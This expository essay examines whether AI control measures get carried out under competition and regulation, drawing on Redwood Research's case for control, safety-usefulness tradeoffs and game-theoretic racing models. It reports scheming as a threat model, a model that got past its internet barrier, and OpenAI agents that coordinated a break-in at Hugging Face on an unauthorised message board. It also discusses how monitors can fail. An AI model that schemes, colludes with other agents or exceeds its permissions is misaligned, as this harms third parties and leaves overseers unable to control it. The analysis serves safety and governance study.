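# Whether AI control can be carried out under competition and government involvement

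## What AI control is and what it takes to carry it out

AI control means measures that limit the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do even if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and works against those measures. *AI Control*, a page by Redwood Research, the group that introduced the term, defines a controlled AI as one that cannot cause damage even if it is egregiously misaligned. The work falls mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete with one another, and governments regulate them, buy from them and take them to court. A control measure protects people only if a company pays to run it, and both competitors and governments affect whether companies do.

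### Control and alignment

Alignment is the attempt to prevent misalignment, mainly by training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Control assumes that this attempt may have failed. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, calls alignment the first line of defence and asks how a developer can limit the harm if it fails. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) compare this approach to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but stays ready to brake.

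The fullest argument for control is Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. The worry behind it is scheming, in which a model hides its misalignment, behaves well under test and acts later to gain power. At the far end lies AI takeover: misaligned AI systems gaining power that humans cannot take back. A scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if alignment failed to prevent the scheming and control then failed to contain it. Written as probabilities:

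P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the model schemes) × P(control fails, given that the model schemes)

Alignment work lowers the chance that a model schemes, and control work lowers the chance that a scheming model causes a catastrophe. Redwood Research's rough guess is that if a developer's own tests put the second chance below 1%, the real figure would probably be 5% to 20%, because the tests can miss things. If we assume, for illustration, a 10% chance that the model schemes, the overall risk is 0.5% to 2%, which is much lower than 10% but still far from what most people would call safe.

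Control is easier to test than alignment. A developer asks a red team, a group of people who play the attacker, to find ways the model could get round the control measures, and then estimates how often those ways would succeed. This tests what the model is able to do, whereas alignment depends on what it is disposed to do, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of that because a scheming model would behave well too. Redwood Research concludes that developers need no fundamental breakthrough to control the first AI systems capable of greatly reducing the risk from later ones, though it concedes that control fails against sufficiently powerful models.

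Redwood Research counts catching a scheming model in the act as a success because the discovery would make a shutdown far more likely. That prediction depends on how the developer's executives would respond. A company with a competitor close behind might instead patch the immediate fault and carry on, in which case catching the model would improve safety much less than the argument assumes.

### The measures, and why they matter most inside the company

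Control measures come in four broad kinds. Monitoring uses other AI systems, which the developer has more reason to trust, to review what a model is doing. Limited permissions deny the model access to data and tools it does not need for its work. In human review, people examine the actions that monitoring has flagged. Incident response covers stopping a model, repairing the damage and finding out what happened. For example, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a system that lets OpenAI halt further model output in its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order.

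How strict the measures need to be depends on what could go wrong. Shah and Flynn accept delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions, but want high-risk actions blocked before they take effect. Their colleagues have run a prototype monitor on a million coding tasks done by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own. Most flagged events came from agents misreading an instruction or being overeager to finish the job. Catching such mistakes is useful to the company in its own right, but it is only indirect evidence of how the monitor would perform against a system that was working against it.

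All four kinds of measure matter most in internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The most advanced systems run there first, and Stix and colleagues expect that some will never be released. AI systems also do more sensitive work internally than they do for customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists these tasks: AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the company's core systems. A misaligned model with these duties could influence its own successors or weaken the safeguards meant to contain it. It would also have the access to do so. According to IT之家, OpenAI employees can let internal models reach the wider internet, staff chat,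 code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model used by an outside customer is kept separate from most of these.

Competition makes it hard to restrict companies' internal use of AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise, including AI research, gives a company an advantage too valuable to forgo. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company with the best AI researcher uses it to pull further ahead and has reason to keep it from the public. Restrictions therefore set a company back most when they apply to internal use, where misalignment could do the most damage and outsiders can see the least.

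In 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. That is no longer true of every company. Google DeepMind designed its control plan for agents working inside Google. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, and requires a safety review before a model enters it. It also says that OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

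### What control costs

*Control tax* is a common name for the operational and financial cost of adding control to an AI system. Monitors are AI models, so they use computing power that the developer could otherwise use to train models or serve customers, and they use more of it as they cover a larger share of activity. Staff must build and test the control measures and review what they flag. Redwood Research treats human oversight as so expensive and slow that a developer can apply it to only a fraction of a model's actions. Agents also take longer to finish their work when they must wait for approval.

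AI control can also require developers to delay their work or do without a model. OpenAI now asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. IT之家 reports that in September 2026, after a model in training got past the barrier between it and the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, but said it made the decision independently of any security incident.

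It is harder for outsiders to see when a developer gives up a use of its models, because there is no date to look for. OpenAI has decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, so they miss some of the practice they could otherwise get. Redwood Research mentions the even simpler option of not using the most powerful models at all in fields where people cannot oversee them well. A developer's safety budget is how much of all this it will accept.

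### Whether anyone will carry it out

Discussions of control often conflate whether a measure would work with whether anyone will carry it out. Most technical research addresses the first question. Redwood Research touches on the second when it notes that evaluating control takes competent, well-resourced people and strong support from the company that owns the model. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) makes a similar distinction for organisations that use a model they do not own, separating a measure's effectiveness from whether the user has the logs, technical access and contractual rights to apply it. A frontier developer seldom lacks access to its own models, but it may be unwilling to pay for control measures or lack the time to carry them out.

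A company may decline to adopt a control measure that works, so a successful experiment does not show that the measure will be adopted, and a refusal does not show that it is useless. But a company's decisions about how to use a measure also affect how well it works. Shah and Flynn judge a monitoring system partly by its coverage, the share of activity it reviews, and by its recall, the share of misaligned behaviour it catches. As an invented example, suppose a monitor catches 90% of the misaligned behaviour in the activity it reviews, and the company saves money by running it on only half of all activity. If misbehaviour is equally common in both halves, the company catches 45% of it, half the figure that an evaluation of the monitor alone would give.

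A developer will carry out AI control only if a decision-maker accepts the drawbacks, the company assigns staff and computing power, there is enough time, and someone can check the work. A rival or a government can change any of these conditions.

Whether a company or government accepts the burden of AI control depends on political will, meaning its leaders' willingness to make sacrifices to reduce AI risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Competition makes the sacrifices larger. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious developer would not fall behind. InfoCom adds that OpenAI chose to pause without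 knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's complaint deserves some skepticism, since a company benefits from rules that slow its competitors. But it did pause, which shows that competition had made caution harder but still possible.

Governments can pressure AI companies to adopt control measures. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the state of California later sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who called the break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the lawsuit gives executives a financial reason to spend on control even if they doubt that their models are misaligned. Governments can also make control harder to carry out.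 InfoCom reports that OpenAI expects states to take a growing interest in the strongest systems for national security and competitiveness, and an official who wants a capability quickly may have little patience for safeguards that delay it.

Accepting AI control in principle means little until a company budgets for it. A rival's progress makes each engineer and each hour of computing more valuable to the teams that build new models, and the control team has to compete with them for both. A government could make this worse by giving the same engineers urgent work, or it could add to the company's resources. Stix and colleagues suggest a trade in which developers tell the government about their internal systems and receive energy supplies and better security in return.

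The time available for AI control depends mostly on lead time, which is how long a leading developer or country could slow down before a rival catches up. An 11-day halt would use a small part of a three-month lead but would exceed a ten-day one. A rival that speeds up therefore reduces the time available for control, even if the leading company values control as much as before. A government can increase that time with a common rule that limits every competing developer at once, since a shared delay doesn't change who is ahead. It can also reduce that time by setting a deadline. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would play.

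The last condition, that someone can check, matters because a developer under pressure can claim more control than it exercises. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, but concedes that full safety cases remain an aspiration. Such documentation is a start, but it is weak evidence if only its author can test it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

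In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi considers the four evaluators credible but their access too narrow. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be cut from the evaluators' reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi thinks this falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

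Altman made that promise in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. Competition more often gives companies reasons for secrecy, but here it encouraged openness. The government's part is less clear. OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. ITPro takes this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, while thezvi writes that nobody was forcing it. The statement ITPro quotes says only that the assessments also support commitments under the accord, which is compatible with either reading. Governments can also reduce outside checking by taking over a project or classifying it. Stix and colleagues mention that frontier companies may merge with government projects, and expect many of the dangers of internal deployment to remain the same if they do. After such a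 merger, the evaluators now entering OpenAI might need a government's permission as well as the company's.

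## How a developer decides how much safety to pay for

A developer that accepts AI control in principle still has to choose which measures to run and when to stop adding them. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, modeled that choice in the organization's June 2026 *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the model, each way of deploying an AI system offers some safety and some usefulness, and the developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for more safety. It picks measures by how much safety each one adds relative to the usefulness lost. The basic idea appeared in an earlier essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, which argued that if people cannot always build systems that are both safe and efficient, users have to trade one for the other.

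In this model, there are two ways to increase safety. Researchers can invent techniques that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, or somebody can get the developer to accept a larger sacrifice, which raises its safety budget. A small increase in the budget might be enough to add another monitor, while a very large one might mean not training or deploying an AI model whose risks the developer cannot reduce.

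Shlegeris defines safety and usefulness differently for different purposes. In control research, safety means how well things go if the model is scheming, and usefulness means how well they go if it is not. Researchers usually simplify safety here to the chance of a catastrophe if the model is scheming. Another option is to measure usefulness by how fast the developer progresses towards its goals, compared with how fast it would if it ignored the risk from its own AI. A safety measure might then reduce usefulness as much as slowing all the company's staff and computing power by 20% would.

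### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the developer can choose among three control measures. Measure A slows research by 1% and cuts the risk by a fifth. Measure B slows research by 2% and cuts the risk by three tenths. Measure C slows research by 4% and cuts the risk by two fifths. Each measure removes its share of whatever risk the others leave, so A and B together leave a risk of 10% × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6%.

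| Safety budget | Best choice | Speed given up | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A and C | 5% | 4.8% |
| 3% | A and B | 3% | 5.6% |
| 1% | A | 1% | 8% |
| 3%, with C at half its cost | A and C | 3% | 4.8% |

The first three rows show the effect of a larger budget, and the last shows the effect of a better technique. Once C slows the developer by 2% instead of 4%, a developer with a 3% budget replaces B with C and reduces the risk to 4.8%, which previously took a 5% budget. Improving C therefore reduces risk as much as persuading the company's executives to give up another 2% of their speed.

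Some savings would not lower the risk, such as cutting B's cost from 2% to 1.5%, which would not bring a better combination within reach at any of the three budgets. Researchers who want to make control cheaper therefore need some idea of what developers are willing to spend. A saving also has to be spent on safety to lower the risk, though the developer might prefer to go faster. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* from GovAI, an AI governance research institute, lets users explore whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems.

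Real decisions are more complicated than this. Two monitors may miss the same behaviour, in which case the second adds less safety than its own test results suggest. Also, no developer knows its starting risk to anywhere near one percentage point.

### A rushed developer with the same aims

Shlegeris writes for an advocate, someone who wants AI to be safe and is deciding where to put their effort. The advocate may have one of two quite different relationships with the developer.

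In one case, the developer shares all of the advocate's beliefs and values but is short of time. Shlegeris calls this a rushed reasonable developer. It might have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. For this developer, he suggests treating safety as the chance that its own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness as the chance that other people don't cause one. The developer then weighs the risk of moving slowly against the risk from its models.

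A developer's safety budget, meaning the speed it gives up for safety, depends partly on its lead over rivals. Suppose the three measures slow the developer by the amounts originally given, and each 1% of speed it gives up adds 0.7 percentage points to the risk that a rival causes a catastrophe. With A and B, the developer faces a 5.6% risk from its own AI and 2.1% from the rival, or 7.7% in total. With all three measures, the risk from its own AI falls to 3.4% but the risk from the rival rises to 4.9%, for a total of 8.3%, so the developer uses only A and B. If it has a longer lead and each 1% of speed adds only 0.3 points, the total is 6.5% with A and B and 5.5% with all three, so it uses all three. The longer lead raises its budget from 3% to 7% of its speed without any change in its values.

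An advocate should therefore be careful about pressing such a developer to spend more on safety. In the short-lead case, adding C would, by the advocate's own estimate, raise the total risk. Shlegeris says that a bigger safety budget is good in cases like this one, but that is true only when the budget grows because the developer's situation has improved, for instance through a longer lead.

He also concludes, more awkwardly, that research into making AI more capable can increase the safety budget. If each further advance is worth less to a developer than the last, a more powerful developer will spend more on safety. He adds that the effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread between companies through their products, new hires, conversations and hacking. Any company that wants to move quickly would welcome this argument, so an advocate might want better evidence for it than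 the company's word.

Better information helps this developer too. If it learns that its models are more likely to scheme than it thought, it can slow down and accept more risk from its rival. If it learns that they are less likely to scheme, it can drop protections it doesn't need.

A budget that is large enough now may not stay large enough. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on how the cost of safety varies with a technology's capability, suggests that for AI the cost probably peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. In *Buck's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Shlegeris wrote that the main scenario for his control research has developers spending perhaps the equivalent of 10% of their budget on cost-effective measures to prevent catastrophes. The 10% figure was a planning assumption, not a measurement of what any company spends.

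### A developer that has other priorities

In the other relationship, which Shlegeris calls limited political will, the developer cares much less than the advocate about the risks. Usefulness here means whatever the developer's decisions aim at, and safety means what the advocate wants. Usefulness and safety overlap, since neither side wants an AI takeover. The developer and the advocate may disagree about how likely misalignment is, or they may want different things. For example, the developer gains from commercial success in a way the advocate does not, and it may have its own view of which country should lead.

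If the disagreement is only about likelihood, the advocate can produce evidence. Shlegeris likes this approach because a developer that changes its mind will be grateful for the help. But he expects the evidence on misalignment to stay confusing enough that developers can partly discredit it, even as AI systems grow more powerful.

Otherwise the advocate needs leverage. The simplest case is a valued employee who can threaten to quit. Shlegeris thinks the most efficient bargain is one in which the company accepts changes up to a fixed limit on their total burden and lets the employees choose them. The employees will choose the changes they think add the most safety within that limit, and because they work there, they can see whether the company keeps the deal. If the limit were a 3% slowdown in research, they would ask for A and B. The tradeoff model works here even though the company has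 no particular interest in the outcome, and the limit would rise if more such employees took part.

This kind of bargaining treats the burden of safety measures as a single total, but the burden falls on particular people. In *Ten people on the inside*, an earlier essay about a few concerned employees with little influence, Shlegeris concluded that their measures would have to be cheap and very easy to comply with. Commenters replied that almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder. A measure that slows the company by 1% might take up a fifth of one engineering team's time, and that team will object.

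### When other people set the demands

The pressure on a developer often comes from people who do not share the advocate's view of what is safe. Shlegeris mentions regulators, governments, poorly informed staff and the public. The developer then tries to satisfy these people, and Shlegeris argues that the tradeoff model no longer applies in that case.

In the invented example, suppose an outside party requires only C, after improvements have reduced C's slowdown to 2%. The developer was willing to give up 3% of its speed, and running A and C together could have brought the risk down to 4.8%. But nobody requires A, so the developer runs C alone and the risk stays at 6%. If C still slowed the developer by 4%, the requirement would leave it both slower and at higher risk than its own best choice within the 3% limit, which is to run A and B for a risk of 5.6%. Reducing C's slowdown doesn't lower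 the risk under this requirement, because the developer has to run C either way, so the company simply keeps the speed it regains.

How poorly a developer chooses safety measures depends on who is asking for them. If employees who have not thought hard about safety complain, the company will choose the cheapest measures that calm them. An advocate can try to direct their anger towards better measures, but Shlegeris considers this a clumsy approach.

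Outside risk assessors concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience, and the company ends up working on the same things. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, sees a similar problem with safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, he argues that asking researchers to show why a model is safe puts them in the wrong frame of mind, particularly at a company that would probably go ahead with the model even if they failed. He expects companies to write bad safety cases, and he thinks their employees would be less likely to look for evidence of danger. He proposes that companies publish the evidence for and against a model's safety, including incidents and interviews with staff, and let independent experts comment on it.

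Greenblatt also raises the main objection to his proposal, that the burden of proof should lie with the developer. When evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it, a lack of compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue, whereas the company's inability to show safety sounds like a reason to stop. He agrees that developers should carry the burden, but doubts that a poor safety case would provoke strong action. This is a prediction about politics, and the objection would be much stronger if a government were ready to halt a company over a weak safety case.

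A developer's own written standards can have the same effect. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with the evaluation group METR on the first such policies in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one purpose of these policies is to make companies hurry to build protections. If a company has said that a certain level of capability is unsafe without certain protections, falling short would be embarrassing. But embarrassment also gives the company a reason not to admit that it has reached that level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic said its own earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause.

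Regulators could avoid much of this by limiting the risk itself. A law could cap the chance of AI takeover that each company may impose per year and let the company find the cheapest way to comply, in which case the tradeoff model would apply again. Shlegeris considers such a law implausible. He expects companies to impose takeover risks of around 10% or 20% a year, and a government that believed those figures would take far more drastic action than setting a limit. If a law does set a limit and companies report that they meet it, he expects their risk assessments to be wrong. Laws that require particular measures are weaker for a different reason, which is that their drafters must choose the measures in advance, favour those that outsiders can verify, and get them past the companies' lobbyists.

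### Political feasibility

For these situations, Shlegeris suggests judging a measure by its political feasibility, meaning how much effort it would take to get companies to adopt it. The cost to the company affects this, but he suspects other things may matter more, such as how easy the request is to understand, whether outsiders can verify compliance, and which groups happen to like it.

A cheap measure can therefore be hard to get. Few people will campaign for a measure if its purpose takes an hour to explain and nobody outside the company can see whether it is running. An expensive measure that everyone understands, such as delaying a release, may have a better chance. To choose between measures, an advocate would need to multiply how much each one reduces risk by how likely the company is to adopt it, then compare the results. In the invented example, it might be better to campaign for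 C than for A and B if the public will support C and has no interest in the others.

Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the deployment of an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but may well allow it if the problem is obscure. Solving a problem that everyone understands could then make things worse, because it removes a reason to wait while the obscure problems remain. He concludes that explaining the obscure problems is the most valuable work.

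The people replying to him were not convinced that leaders wait even when a problem is obvious. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that people can be remarkably good at not noticing a problem when they have an incentive not to. One contract is not much evidence about how leaders would treat a risk of takeover, but it suggests that a safety concern can be easy to understand and still be disregarded when the customer wants the product. The same is probably true of a control measure.

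### Checking control from outside

Shlegeris favours control partly because he wants measures that still work when the company running them is not very sincere. He thinks outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment, because an outside red team does not have to trust the company's intentions. The team does need access to the measures as the company actually runs them.

A commenter on Shlegeris's essay doubts that cheap control measures will keep working, arguing that researchers in the field have not adjusted enough to how well AI systems can now hack. Monitors and other control measures are software, with weaknesses that a capable attacker can exploit. Companies also fairly often test versions of their models that do not refuse harmful requests by giving them targets to attack, with less monitoring than usual. The commenter would welcome a set of cheap techniques that companies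 could easily adopt, but worries that better hacking will undo much of the benefit.

The Hugging Face break-in makes this worry harder to dismiss. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, Greenblatt and two METR staff members investigated and found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The incident shows that models inside a frontier developer can already carry out a long attack together. But because the agents attacked another company's systems, we can't infer from it how often a well-designed set of control measures would fail.

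If better hacking halved the effect of every measure in the invented example, A and B would still slow the developer's research by 3% but would leave a risk of about 7.7% instead of 5.6%. Using all three measures would slow research by 7%, as before, and still leave a risk of 6.1%.

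## Why competition reduces safety effort: the formal models

A developer with a rival close behind gives up less speed for safety. In the invented example of a rushed developer, the pressure from the rival was set at a fixed amount of extra risk for each 1% of speed lost. Formal models of racing derive that pressure from what each developer stands to gain and lose. In these models, developers are players in a game who choose how careful or how fast to be. Most of the models are solved for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone, even if all the players dislike the result.

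### Skimping on precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

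A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The algebra is shortest when no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

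s = μ / (e × n)

with s staying at 1 if the formula gives more than that. Extra teams and extra enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ raises it, because skill then decides more of the race and cutting corners gains a team less.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

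| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, as does a leader that sees a rival close behind. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so two evenly matched teams take almost no precautions. Lead time affects a real developer's safety budget in the same way.

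Some of these lessons have exceptions. At low enmity, open knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the lower half of the table. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters greatly. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

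### A race through the takeoff period

The teams in that model choose once, and nothing happens until one of them wins. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds time, computing power and learning. Gan's model follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

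Each developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The baseline shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the total doubles every six months. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and grows according to

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K)

where K is computing power, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is. Because better models help with research, φ rises tenfold over the period. The square root means that four times the computing power only doubles the pace. At full speed the period takes 18 months, of which the first half of the capability range takes about 15 and the second half about 3.

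Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger from then on. The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger from having a model of capability F in use, and it builds up month by month. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the danger from training. Each increase in capability adds its own danger because a stronger model may behave in ways nobody has seen before.

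With a 5% share, safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, or about 1.03 a year. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. If the developers instead pause capability research for a year at the start, continue safety research, and then resume capability research along the same path, the later hazard falls to 1.39 × 0.36, or about 0.49. The models in use during the pause add roughly 0.02, so the probability is 40%.

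Gan took the 75% and 40% figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the rate of safety learning to make the model reproduce them, so neither is a finding.

### The contest and the shared hazard

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them own. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps the basic value of its business, and one also wins commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning, so one that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

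Gan calculates how much hazard one more month of delay would have to remove for a developer to accept it. If the industry decided together, it would require 0.25%, the monthly rate at which it discounts later profits. A single developer would require about 8.3%, or 33 times as much, for two reasons. Its own slowdown makes all three developers safer, but it counts only its third of that benefit, which raises the requirement to 0.75%. It would also lose ground in the contest, which adds another 7.5 percentage points.

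A common rule, in this model, sets one research share for every developer so as to maximise their joint payoff. Gan compares it with racing:

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
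| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The unlimited common rule practically ends capability research. The developers still reach the end of the period because their computing power doubles between 11 and 12 times in 69 months, a nearly 3,000-fold increase. It is hard to imagine a government enforcing such a rule for almost six years while the supply of chips kept growing at that rate. The version with a 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what a real rule could do, and it still leaves a 47% risk.

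The contest and the shared hazard make each other worse. If Gan removes the contest but keeps the shared hazard, the risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan keeps the contest but makes each developer count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk is 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two cases, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

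Open publication would remove both forces. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance everyone's systems together. Gan finds that developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and rivals abroad can also read what they publish.

### Restraint by one developer, and the White House Accord

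When one developer alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, the limit in the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the two rivals, and the cautious developer is as exposed to it as they are. A milder limit does hardly any better in proportion, since one developer holding itself to 10% research achieves 30% of the risk reduction that a common 10% rule would.

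In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small act of restraint by one company depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a company's value. If the prize were smaller than in the baseline, rivals would speed up. A voluntary pledge by all three companies to go slowly would not hold, because each could gain by breaking it.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer still gains just as much from going faster, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Audits could still raise safety effort, so he models every developer devoting 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. Racing developers then raise their research share from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from customers, and the risk is still 53.6%.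 With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

The finding on the accord follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because Gan's developers choose only their speed and the accord does not restrict it. The model leaves out the possibility that an audit could slow a developer by leading its board to halt a training run. Gan also acknowledges that it cannot measure how well the monitoring and oversight work. The 53.6% figure is more informative, since it suggests that a fivefold increase in safety spending would leave most of the danger in place if developers were still free to race.

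Developers in Gan's model never reduce their safety effort, because Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. Gan has to fix it because serving customers earns nothing in the model, so a developer free to choose would move computing power from customers to safety. Competition causes harm in this model by leaving less time to learn.

### Where the calibration breaks down

Gan offers the numbers as illustrations, not as estimates of any developer's abilities or of the real risk. Even the 50% research share is an assumption. He adjusted the contest until racing developers chose that share, so the model is not evidence that real companies race that hard.

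The fit fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no setting of the contest then makes 50% an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so a developer avoids more exposure by hurrying through it. If Gan leaves the contest at its original setting, developers still race, but faster than he assumed, going to 95%, the most the model allows.

It also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because a month of delay then reduces the risk so little that developers would pass 50% research even without a contest. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are below that limit, at 5% to 10%, but these are for AI in general, and he expects the figure for an all-out takeoff to be higher. In his lower case, where the probability at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%,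 and the contest's average share of the blame falls from 65% to 44%.

The case for delay also depends on safety research progressing over time. If S stayed at zero, delay would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

### Whether rivals can hold back together

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so none can hold back on condition that the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows this kind of conditional restraint. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing, while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed g. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm passes the threshold. The firms can avoid this by pacing, which means advancing along the threshold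 together.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing, and racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, the firms may either race or pace. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

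In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other firm to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and the rival never stops racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though two firms starting level at the threshold would each earn more by pacing.

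Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race if the other breaks away, but each must be able to notice when that happens. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which a firm's new models stay internal and hidden from its rival. A longer lag lets a firm that breaks away build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and in the middle range pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Disclosing what internal models can do is therefore valuable.

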